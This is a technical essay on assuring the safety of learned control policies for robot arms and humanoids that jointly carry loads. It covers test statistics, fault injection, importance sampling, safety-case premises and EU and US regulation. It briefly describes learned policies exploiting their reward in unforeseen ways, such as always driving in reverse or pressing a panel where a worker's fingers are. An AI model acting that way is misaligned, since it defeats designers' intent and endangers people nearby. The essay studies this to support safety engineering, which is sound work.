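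These checks show that a message arrived intact, on time and from the right sender, but not that its contents were correct when it was sent. If someone has knocked the camera, the wrong position of the load will still pass every check. The checks also make stops more frequent, because an arm has to treat every rejected message as lost. With a shared load, safety-rated messages are therefore useful only if the arms can stop together when the messages fail.

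### Robots that have to balance

Neither part of ISO 10218 covers the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. For wheeled bases, ANSI describes a three-part American standard, R15.08, that covers the design, integration and use of industrial mobile robots. ISO's general standard for industrial mobile robots is still a working draft, and it excludes robots that actively balance.

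Existing standards leave a wider gap for balancing robots. In the proposal for a new standard, BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and that ISO 13482, the service robot standard, does not address industrial workplaces. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels.

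The ISO 25785-1 project was at the working-draft stage in June 2025. ISO now lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change, and no manufacturer can yet claim to meet a finished version. Work on a European version, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, began in January 2026.

The draft covers the robots themselves, including any arms they have. A second part, to be published later, will cover integrating them into a workplace. Humanoids that carry a box together will need both parts, because much of the danger comes from the load and from what one robot does when another fails. Until the second part is published, engineers who want to keep people clear of such a team have to allow for the full length of a falling robot and any part of the load it pulls down.

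## What tests can show about rare failures

Standards express the reliability of a safety function in dangerous failures per hour. Papers on learned robot teams rarely report hourly rates, and a result such as "eight out of ten" can mean very different things.

Luo and colleagues report that eight of ten training runs succeeded with two arms, and *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation* reports nine of ten with three. These counts help an engineer estimate how often training another policy will fail. They don't show how often a trained policy drops its load, because each run produces a different policy and researchers put a successful one on the robots.

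In a trial, a trained policy repeats its task, as in the five attempts by Shibata and colleagues' wheeled robots to carry a board. Trials estimate how often the policy fails under the test conditions. Longer operation brings other conditions, because over months of work the grippers wear, the loads vary and people walk in at bad moments. Sixty lifts as long as Luo and colleagues' real lift, which took 24 seconds, would total only 24 minutes of operation.

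### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a lift fails with probability p, and each lift is independent of the others. The chance of n lifts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
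|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, p_max is close to 3/n. The same rule works for time, so T hours without a dangerous failure rule out rates above about 3/T per hour. The 24 minutes of clean lifts therefore rule out only rates above about 7.5 per hour. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and showing a rate that low takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is about 340 years for one work cell running day and night, or 3.4 years for a hundred cells if they all run the same policy under the same conditions. A single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

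These bounds assume independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. Suppose a tester calibrates the camera six times and runs ten lifts after each calibration. If failures depend entirely on the calibration, the 60 lifts provide only six independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 39%.

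### How many trials recent studies run

Most of the recent statistical work tests whether one policy is better than another, which takes fewer trials than measuring a rare failure but still more than many studies include. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), estimating one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, allowing a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing the difference.

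Large differences between methods show up in fewer trials. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), the new method assembled a gear in 25 of 30 real trials (95% interval 66.4% to 92.7%), while the best competing method succeeded in 11 of 30 (21.9% to 54.5%). *SHAPE* (2026) ran 20 trials on each of three tasks and reported exact intervals for the 60 trials combined. Reporting such intervals is good practice for comparing methods, but a pooled rate can hide poor performance on one task.

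*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports nearly 2,700 real-world trials, and the researchers rechecked the scoring of about 27% of them. Rechecking matters more as failures get rarer, because if a scorer mislabels one trial in 100, the results can't establish a failure rate of one in 1,000. Even 2,700 trials of a single policy without a failure would only lower the upper bound on its failure rate to about 0.1% per trial.

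Testers can run fewer trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but they need a statistical test designed for this, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test produces false alarms. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes such a test, which needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. It also told policies apart faster when testers scored partial progress instead of only success or failure.

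The right unit to count in a test depends on the claim the test is meant to support. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of attempts. Sixty clean lifts of one component therefore provide little evidence about how the robots will handle a different one.

### A fault-injection campaign for a two-arm lift

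Testers can study rare faults without waiting for them by using fault injection, which means causing the faults deliberately and measuring what the arms do. Some teams of robots that carry loads have been tested this way on a small scale. *MASkillBlender* (2026) gave each humanoid in a carrying team its own control delay of 0, 10 or 20 ms, but kept that delay constant throughout the episode, so it didn't test jitter. *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) dropped 20% of the policy's outputs to simulated drones and delayed the rest by up to 30 ms. The drones coped because each output planned the next two seconds of flight. Arms that receive one velocity command at a time have no planned motion to follow when a command is lost or late.

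A fuller test campaign could use Luo and colleagues' central policy, which needs joint readings from both arms. The table gives a possible set of faults, all applied to one arm's readings. The fault levels include 20% and 50% message loss and delays of 100 and 300 ms, the levels at which Bansal and Gangwani recommend reporting results.

| Fault | Five levels |
|---|---|
| Messages lost, each independently | 0, 5, 20, 50 and 80% |
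| Added delay | 0, 50, 100, 300 and 500 ms |
| Fixed offset in the measured gripper position | 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 mm |

Each fault starts at a random moment in one of four phases (gripping, lift-off, steady rise or holding at the top) and lasts until the phase ends. Combining every level with every phase makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 conditions. Testing each condition 60 times takes 30,000 lifts, or 200 hours of motion at 24 seconds per lift. If resetting the bench takes a minute per lift, the campaign needs another 500 hours. Testers could run the whole grid in simulation first, then use most of the hardware time for conditions where the simulated force comes close to its limit.

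The results would show where performance breaks down. If the squeeze on the component stays low at a 100 ms delay but rises sharply at 300 ms, engineers know roughly how old a reading the arms can safely use. For any one condition, 60 clean trials put the failure rate below 4.9%, but testers can't claim this for all 500 conditions at once. If every condition had a true failure rate of 5%, about 23 would still produce 60 clean trials by luck.

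Fault injection can also support a claim about failures per hour if engineers know how often the fault occurs. Suppose the link between the arms fails once in 1,000 hours. If 60 injected outages cause no dangerous failure, then outages cause fewer than about one dangerous failure per 20,000 hours (0.049 ÷ 1,000 per hour). With 3,000 clean trials, which take 20 hours of motion, the bound falls to one per million hours. These trials are far quicker than waiting 340 years, but the bound covers only that fault and requires the injected outages to resemble real ones. If the link actually fails once in ten hours, the bound is 100 times higher.

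### What to record besides success

A lift can succeed after squeezing the component almost to breaking point. Testers should therefore record the following in every trial:

| Measurement | What a success rate would hide |
|---|---|
| Peak internal force, and the force left after the fault ends | Near-breakage, or a squeeze that never relaxes |
| Drops and slips, with the height of the load | A slip that the gripper happened to catch |
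| Stopping time and distance of each arm | Arms that both stop, but at different times |
| Smallest separation between the load and a test dummy | A load that swings close to where a person would stand |
| Commands changed by a safety filter, and stops by the operator | A poor policy that the protections rescued |

*Robots that Collaborate* (2026) describes tests of two real robots that were trained from demonstrations and work together without exchanging messages. One test unexpectedly delays one robot to see whether its partner yields. Besides success, the researchers record whether both robots reach set checkpoints within a time tolerance and without a disruptive interaction. For arms that hold one object, testers could use the start of the lift and the start of braking as checkpoints.

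Measuring forces also makes trials without failures more informative. If the limit is 100 N, a set of 60 lifts that peak at around 40 N is more reassuring than a set of 60 that peak at around 95 N. But the measured peaks don't show how large the squeeze force would be if a new kind of fault occurred.

### What the campaign would miss

At each loss level, the campaign drops messages independently. At 20 messages a second and 20% loss, the chance of losing ten given consecutive messages is about one in ten million, so those tests would almost never include a half-second gap. Bursts of lost messages therefore need separate tests. Adding five burst lengths to the campaign would raise it to 2,500 conditions and 1,000 hours of motion.

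The grid combines message loss, delay and sensing error, but not with a stalled motor, a worn gripper or a power fault. Each added fault multiplies the number of conditions. Bansal and Gangwani varied six faults one at a time, with 11 levels of each and 30 episodes per condition. Their whole benchmark took 29,700 runs, which one processor core finished in about three and a half minutes because the simulated world was simple. Testing every combination of those levels would require about 1.8 million conditions for each task and method. They left the full analysis of combined faults to future work.

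Tests can also miss failures that depend on timing. Suppose a fault is dangerous only if it starts in the 50 ms when the gripper first touches the handle. If the gripping phase lasts six seconds and faults start at random, 60 trials have only a 40% chance of including at least one that starts in that window. Testers can cover the window by using the force sensor to trigger some faults at the moment of contact.

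People are harder to include in tests. Testers can't ask a volunteer to put a hand under a falling component, and a dummy makes only the movements someone has programmed. Testers may never think to program a worker's attempt to grab a load that looks unsteady, which adds an outside force when the arms are already out of sync.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling makes simulated tests more efficient by running risky situations more often than they occur in reality, then giving those results less weight. If a situation has probability p in real use and probability q in the tests, each result from it gets the weight p/q.

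Suppose the component sits crookedly in a gripper in one lift in 1,000, and the tester arranges this in half of 2,000 simulated lifts. Each crooked lift then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of the 1,000 crooked lifts fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is

100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about a million lifts to produce 100 failures. However, the 1,000 clean ordinary lifts only rule out failure rates above 0.3%, which is 30 times the estimate. The estimate is therefore good only if crooked grips really do cause nearly all the failures. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes the same weakness in general terms, noting that the method can fail when the chosen tests don't cover the failures well.

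He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling to test a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground. Under ordinary sampling, the robot's original policy failed in 3.6 of 10,000 runs. The researchers trained a network to predict which terrain would cause a failure, then sampled that terrain more often while leaving every terrain some chance of selection. With this method, the original policy failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 runs, compared with about 43 expected failures under ordinary sampling.

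The gain was less clear on a real arm that placed a banana on a plate. Fifty weighted trials gave an estimated failure rate of 3.72%, with a 95% interval of 1.31% to 6.63%. Because a few trials had most of the weight, the effective sample size was only about 12. He and colleagues state that their results are not a safety certification for places with people.

Another method estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. Suppose one simulated lift in ten squeezes the component with more than 50 N. The tester runs variations of those lifts and finds that one in ten exceeds 100 N, then repeats the process for 150 N and 200 N. Four rounds of 1,000 lifts can estimate a probability of one in 10,000. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines such steps with importance sampling and estimates probabilities between one in 100 and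 one in 100,000 in numerical examples.

Engineers who want to fix failures, and don't need to know how often they happen, can search for them directly. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail at grasping, insertion or drawer opening. Tests on real robots confirmed that some of these shapes caused trouble in grasping and insertion. For two arms, a search could vary when an arm stalls and the direction of a camera offset to find the combination that squeezes the object hardest.

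A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. If engineers retrain the policy to fix a failure, the earlier clean trials no longer count as evidence about the new policy, because they were run on the old one.

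### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated lifts are cheap but biased, and real lifts are accurate but few. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two by running some tests both ways. Their method, SureSim, builds on this estimate:

real performance ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired tests

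Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of 2,000 simulated lifts. In 60 paired tests, it succeeds 93% of the time in simulation but 85% on the real arms. Subtracting this 8-point gap from 95% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 87%. SureSim also calculates an interval that is valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the tests are a random sample of the conditions that matter.

Badithela and colleagues tested policies that picked up toy kitchen items with one Franka arm, scoring partial success from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, they tested 60 objects both in simulation and on the real arm, with five real attempts at each. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which would have required over 25% more real tests without simulation. With a second policy and a correlation of 0.59, the figure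 was just over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was −0.05, and the simulations did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

One possible objection to testing in simulation is that simulators are worst at contact, which is what matters most when two arms hold one object. Badithela and colleagues list contact physics and friction among the causes of the gap between simulation and reality. The gripper part missing from Luo and colleagues' simulator is one example. An error in stiffness is enough to invalidate a force test, however many lifts are simulated. If the simulated arms are as soft as the soft pair and the real ones as stiff as the stiff pair, a 5 mm mismatch produces 7.5 N in simulation and 100 N in reality.

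Part of this objection has a good answer. The paired tests measure the simulator's average error, so a bad simulator makes SureSim less useful but doesn't invalidate its interval. Testers can also pair measurements of peak force, which would expose a wrong stiffness even if every lift succeeded. Engineers can use even an inaccurate simulator to find dangerous test cases, since they can check the results on the real arms.

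The reply doesn't work for rare failures. Even if the simulated and real lifts have the same outcome in all 60 pairs, they could still differ in up to 4.9% of lifts. A grip that slips once in 1,000 real lifts but never in simulation would probably not appear in the pairs. Without further evidence about contact, no number of simulated lifts can bring the bound on real failures below 4.9%, the same bound that 60 real lifts without a failure give by themselves. For the arms discussed here, SureSim is a good way to estimate ordinary performance with fewer real lifts, but it can't show that dangerous failures are rare.

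### Operating records

Records from daily use would cover the wear, unusual loads and human behaviour that tests leave out. The research papers on robot arms with learned control are of little help because neither Luo and colleagues nor the three-arm study reports hours of operation.

An injury count is also hard to interpret without the number of hours worked. If a team of robots worked beside people for 2,000 hours without injuring anyone, the injury rate could still be as high as one in about 670 hours. Protective stops, slips and tripped force limits happen more often than injuries, so counting them would reveal problems sooner, but converting those counts into an injury rate requires knowing how often such events lead to harm.

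A useful record would have to include which version of the policy was running and how long people were nearby. It should also include every lost link and sensor fault, even those that caused no trouble. Engineers could then calculate the fault rates they need to convert fault-injection results into dangerous failures per hour.

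## The case for deployment, premise by premise

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Test results and fault rates can justify running robots near people only as part of such an argument. Splitting the argument into premises lets a reviewer challenge each one separately.

Suppose a company wants two fixed arms to carry panels from a rack to a bench, where a worker fits clips to them. Each panel is 2 m long and weighs 4 kg. The arms carry one panel a minute, 1.2 m above the floor, at up to 0.25 m/s. A learned central policy receives both arms' joint angles and the panel's position from a camera. The arms are the soft pair from the beam example. A cap on the distance between gripper and target limits each arm's spring force to 30 N, which is enough for its 20 N share of the weight. The company will accept at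 most one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d.

The safety case has five premises:

1. Engineers have found every way the team can injure someone.
2. For each of these, a safety function independent of the policy keeps the harm within limits.
3. Those functions keep working during the lost message, delay or sensor fault that upsets the policy.
4. Where no such function exists, as for a dropped panel, tests of the policy are enough.
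5. Conditions in use stay within those tested, and every retraining reopens the case.

### Premise 1: the list of hazards is complete

A neural network can produce endlessly many motions, but those motions can physically injure someone in only a few ways. The arms or the panel can strike or trap a person, or the arms can drop or break the panel. Engineers can therefore list the ways an injury could happen without predicting the motions.

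One established method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies words such as "no", "more" and "late" to everything that passes through the system. Applying "late" to the panel's position, for example, shows that the arms could steer by an old image. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) includes a HAZOP of a simulated delivery vehicle, which showed that about 20 time steps in a hazardous area could endanger the cargo.

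But a learned policy can find a way to do the task that nobody considered. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that earns its reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The panel policy might learn to steady the panel by pressing it against the bench, where the worker's fingers are.

A second team can check the list of hazards by doing its own analysis without seeing the first team's. Suppose the first team finds 20 hazards, the second finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The second team found 75% of the first team's hazards, so its 18 are probably about 75% of the total, which would be 24. Together the teams found 23, so about one is missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to miss the same obscure hazards.

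Fenced trials provide a further check. If 3,000 lifts reveal no new hazard, new hazards appear in fewer than about 0.1% of lifts under those conditions. This estimate does not cover hazards that arise only when the worker is present.

### Premise 2: something other than the policy limits the harm

| Route to injury | Function outside the policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arms or panel strike the worker | Speed limit and separation monitoring | The panel may hide the worker from the sensor |
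| Panel pins the worker to the bench | Force cap in each arm, 60 N for the pair | A bare edge can still exceed the pressure limit |
| Arms break the panel | The same force cap | A cracked panel may break at a lower force |
| One arm stops and the other pulls | Coordinated stop | A grip that has already failed |
| Panel falls | None | Everything |

These functions are appealing because they should work whatever the policy commands. Engineers can test this by replacing the policy with a program that sends the worst commands they can devise, such as driving the arms towards each other at full speed. If forces and distances stay within limits, the result also supports using any later policy with the same hardware. No test can cover every sequence of commands, but a force cap is simple enough that engineers can also check its code and circuits.

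A safety filter that slows only one arm makes the two arms squeeze or stretch the panel. A bare panel edge can also exceed the pressure limit, even at 60 N. The tests therefore have to include both arms, a real panel and a stop triggered on only one arm.

### Premise 3: the protections outlast the fault

The force cap needs no messages, so a communication failure can't disable it. An offset in a joint sensor doesn't defeat it either, because the controller calculates the spring force from the same reading it compares with the target. If messages stop, a shared braking deadline expires and triggers the coordinated stop.

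This premise usually fails because of a shared part. Suppose the company also uses the policy's camera for separation monitoring, and someone knocks it out of position once every 2,000 hours. The policy's estimate of the panel's position and the monitor's estimate of the worker's position are then wrong at the same time. If nothing detects the offset, the monitor has a dangerous failure rate of at least 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 500 times the limit for level d, however reliable the monitor's electronics are.

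To defend the premise, engineers can list every component that both the policy and a safety function depend on, including power supplies, clocks and mounting brackets. They can then make each one fail during a lift and measure the forces and stopping times. In this cell, a separate laser scanner would remove the dependence on the camera. A fault in a motor's current sensor would still matter, because the force cap works only if the motor produces the torque that the controller requests.

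### Premise 4: tests are enough for a dropped panel

A 4 kg panel that falls 1.2 m lands with about 47 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 400 times what it has when moving at 0.25 m/s. None of the functions in the table prevents such a fall.

The best argument for relying on tests is that they measure drops directly, including those whose causes nobody understands, and don't need a model of friction. However, even after 3,000 lifts without a drop, the true drop rate could still be one in 1,000, which at one lift a minute means a drop every 17 hours. Showing that the rate is below one drop per million hours would take about 180 million lifts without a drop.

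The company might reply that a drop injures someone only if the worker's foot is under the panel. If a foot were there in one lift in 100, independently of whether the panel falls, 1.8 million clean lifts would be enough, which still means 30,000 hours of testing. The independence is also doubtful, because the worker stands close to the panel while pushing clips into it, and the pushing could loosen the grip.

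Premise 4 is therefore false for this cell. The practical answer is to design a function that prevents the drop. Gripper fingers could hook under the panel's frame and catch the panel if the policy lets it slip. A switch on each hook would block the lift until the hook is in place. Carrying the panel lower also helps, since a 10 cm fall releases only about 4 joules.

### Premise 5: the tests still apply

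A factory cell suits this premise because the company controls much of what happens there. It can fix the panel type and lighting. The arms can weigh each panel at lift-off and reject any that is too heavy, and software can stop the lift if camera readings are too old. If the company also freezes the policy, the policy's parameters stay as they were in the tests.

These checks cover only conditions that someone thought to measure, and each condition can be normal while the combination is new. Ten conditions with three ranges each have 59,049 combinations. Better evidence would come from logging the conditions in every real lift and having engineers regularly compare them with the test conditions. When the two differ, the company would run more tests or narrow the permitted use.

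After each retraining, the company has to repeat any test that depended on the old policy. Repeating 3,000 lifts at one a minute takes 50 hours. The tests with deliberately bad commands remain valid, which is a strong practical reason to base most of the case on functions outside the policy.

### How much assurance does the policy need?

Engineers disagree about how much of the case should depend on the policy. Some think a learned controller needs no assurance of its own when certified safety functions surround it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) includes this design among three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The panel cell belongs to the second group.

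Suppose a safety function fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a self-test every eight hours finds the failure. If the policy gives a dangerous command every few minutes, almost every failure leads to a dangerous event before the next test. Such events still occur only about once in a million hours, so even a very poor policy meets the company's target.

Suppose a good policy gives a dangerous command only once in 1,000 hours. A failed function goes unnoticed for four hours on average, so the chance that it is out of action when the command comes is four in a million. By the same arithmetic, dangerous events then occur at about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing that the policy is this good takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command, compared with 3 million hours to support the company's target from the policy alone. However, we can multiply these probabilities only if the policy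 and the function fail independently.

A second view is that engineers must assure the policy too. Imrie and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning policy is closely tied to the behaviour of the whole system, so its safety requirements overlap with the system's. In the panel cell, the policy also determines how often the protections act. Each stop leaves a heavy object in the air between two machines, so a policy that causes many stops creates risk even if every stop works.

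The strictest view is that only verified controllers, whose behaviour engineers can prove within stated assumptions, should be used near people. One argument for this view comes from an article on AI in machine protection in DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of Germany's statutory accident insurers. According to the article, classical methods can't rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. Such systems are deterministic at their core, but tiny changes in conditions can make their behaviour seem unpredictable.

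This is a good reason to keep a neural network out of the protective stop. It is a weaker reason to ban learned motion, because a proof about a conventional controller also depends on assumptions about friction, mass and stiffness. If the panel is more slippery than assumed, a verified controller will drop it too. Conventional two-arm controllers have dropped objects in experiments.

For collisions and trapping, the first view is persuasive if the company can establish premises 2 and 3. It doesn't cover the dropped panel until the hooks are fitted. Where there is no independent function and testing would take millions of hours, the learned controller shouldn't run near people, as the strict view holds, though a verified controller may not solve the problem either.

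### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

To assure a policy, engineers can follow the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which provides a process for collecting evidence and reusable patterns for turning that evidence into a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a machine-learning component in an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. According to that paper, the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, and the argument patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims and the evidence for them.

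AMLAS was written for supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues adapted the method into AMLAS-RL. The table applies the six stages of AMLAS-RL to the panel cell.

| Stage | Question for the panel team |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Which of the cell's safety requirements depend on the policy? |
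| 2. Safety requirements | What must the policy achieve, such as a limit on the squeezing force? |
| 3. Data management | What must the simulator include, and how will each team test the policy? |
| 4. Model learning | Which reward and network did the developers use, and did the policy pass their tests? |
| 5. Verification | Does it also pass tests that the developers have not seen? |
| 6. Deployment | Does the whole cell meet its requirements with the policy installed? |

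Stage 3 changes most. Instead of collecting datasets, the developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see. The simulator has to meet four criteria that AMLAS applies to data:

- **Relevance:** the policy's inputs resemble those it will receive in use, including camera delay.
- **Accuracy:** the simulated arms have the right stiffness.
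- **Balance:** training includes enough difficult lifts as well as easy ones.
- **Completeness:** the simulated conditions cover those in the cell, including a dead link.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the process on their simulated vehicle, which had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous areas and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The table gives the results.

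| Test | Reached the goal (%) | Average time in hazardous areas (steps) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2 | 15.9 | 7.6 |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8 | 15.5 | 5.4 |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6 | 23.5 | 7.6 |
| Mathematical model built from 5,000 trials | 60.4 | 17.5 | 5.8 |

The policy passed the general tests and failed the targeted ones, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3. The failure is a good argument for independent verification, because the developers' own tests did not reveal the problem.

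The example also shows how easily a test can fail to check the requirement it is meant to check. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the results are averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.5. The success rates are also too close to 60% to show whether the true rate is above it. With 500 trials, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 65%.

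The published formulas for the formal requirements swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal, so as printed, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a printing error, since the reported results make sense.

AMLAS-RL's developers have not yet tried it on a physical robot but plan to do so next. The method organises the evidence well, but following all six stages doesn't establish a failure rate. To establish one, the panel team would still need the lifts and operating hours.

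### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469, published in January 2024, describes risk factors and methods. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to go further, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to BSI, the series still covers the same three uses of AI, with specific detail on machine learning and some discussion of security threats.

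The work is unfinished. ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1 in May 2024. Part 3 was a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A company that builds the panel cell now can use TR 5469 to choose an architecture, but it can't yet show compliance with a complete set of requirements for learned safety functions.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the legal requirements for new machines. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction to the original text, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

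The two arms count as one machine because they work as a single unit. A company that builds the cell for its own use has the duties of a manufacturer. The Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so many of the robots in published experiments may fall outside it.

Several requirements resemble the premises of the safety case. A control fault, or the loss or return of power or a network connection, must not create a hazardous situation or cause anything the machine holds to fall. When machines work together, the stop controls must also stop any linked equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. These rules set no acceptable rate of drops, which is another reason for the company to fit hooks instead of relying on premise 4.

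The Regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems and keep that data for a year.

Some learned systems need an independent assessment before sale. The European Parliament lists six categories, two of which concern machine learning:

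- safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions
- machinery with such systems built in, where the assessment covers only those systems

Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that the assessment must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

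### Does a frozen policy count?

None of the Regulation's 38 definitions explains "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers any system whose behaviour came from machine learning, including a reinforcement-learning policy frozen after training, because learned behaviour is hard to predict whether or not the learning continues. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading.

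The narrower reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen policy no longer evolves. DGUV Test, the testing and certification body of Germany's accident insurers, similarly distinguishes systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning. Its principles hold that systems that keep learning must not have a dangerous influence on safety functions. However, these principles do not interpret the Regulation.

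Official guidance may help, but it is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group had approved four chapters of its guide by 11 November 2026, none of them devoted to AI safety functions. The guide's editors had not yet fully approved the draft on that subject. The finished guide won't be legally binding.

For the panel cell, the question matters only if a learned component ensures a safety function. The policy moves the panel, while the force cap and scanner protect the worker, so the policy probably falls outside both categories under either reading. That changes if the company relies on the policy to slow down near people, or replaces the scanner with a neural network that detects people in camera images. In either case, planning for a notified body would be prudent until the law is clearer.

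### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those requirements and changed how they apply to machinery.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements apply to listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification |
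| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements apply to high-risk AI in certain regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements apply under the Machinery Regulation |

Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on quality management and monitoring products after sale. Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers may therefore have to follow the Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour before the more detailed AI requirements take effect.

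It is harder to tell whether the panel policy will count as high-risk. The European Union explains the change by saying that an AI system meant only for automation doesn't fulfil a safety function. But the amended definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A policy that can drop a panel on someone could meet that description. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower, because it excludes parts the machine needs to function. The hooks would also make it easier to argue that a policy failure doesn't endanger anyone.

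A planned monthly retraining could fall outside the definition of a "substantial modification" in the European Union's machinery rules, even though it invalidates the policy's test results. A change meets that definition only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require new guards, protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. Premise 5 is therefore stricter than this part of the law.

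Compliance with ISO 10218:2025 may not fill the gaps. The European Commission's minutes from April 2026 record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. The Commission will add restrictions where needed when it lists these standards under the new Regulation. A robot cell could then comply fully with the robot standard and still need separate evidence for a learned safety function.

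### The United States

American law has no direct equivalent of these rules for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has no specific standards for the robotics industry, according to its *Robotics*. Employers must follow general rules, such as those on machine guarding and cutting off hazardous energy during maintenance. States with their own approved programmes may set stricter rules.

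The national robot standard, R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of ISO 10218:2025. It is voluntary, but Mehta (2025) connects it to OSHA's General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. An employer who ignored the standard might therefore find it harder to argue that a hazard was unknown. In January 2026, Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (2026) reported the release of a third part for companies that use robot cells. ANSI says this part covers safe operation, risk assessment and personnel safety.

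The main difference between Europe and the United States is when the evidence is required. In Europe, the manufacturer of the panel cell must show that it meets the requirements before selling it or putting it into service, and some learned safety functions need outside assessment. In the United States, the federal duty falls on the employer who runs the cell, and no robot-specific OSHA standard depends on whether the cell's policy is self-evolving. The physical risk to the worker is the same in both, so a company that sells in both markets would do well to prepare one safety case.

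### Evidence at three levels of exposure

How much evidence the company needs depends on how close people get to the moving arms.

| Exposure | What the case must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
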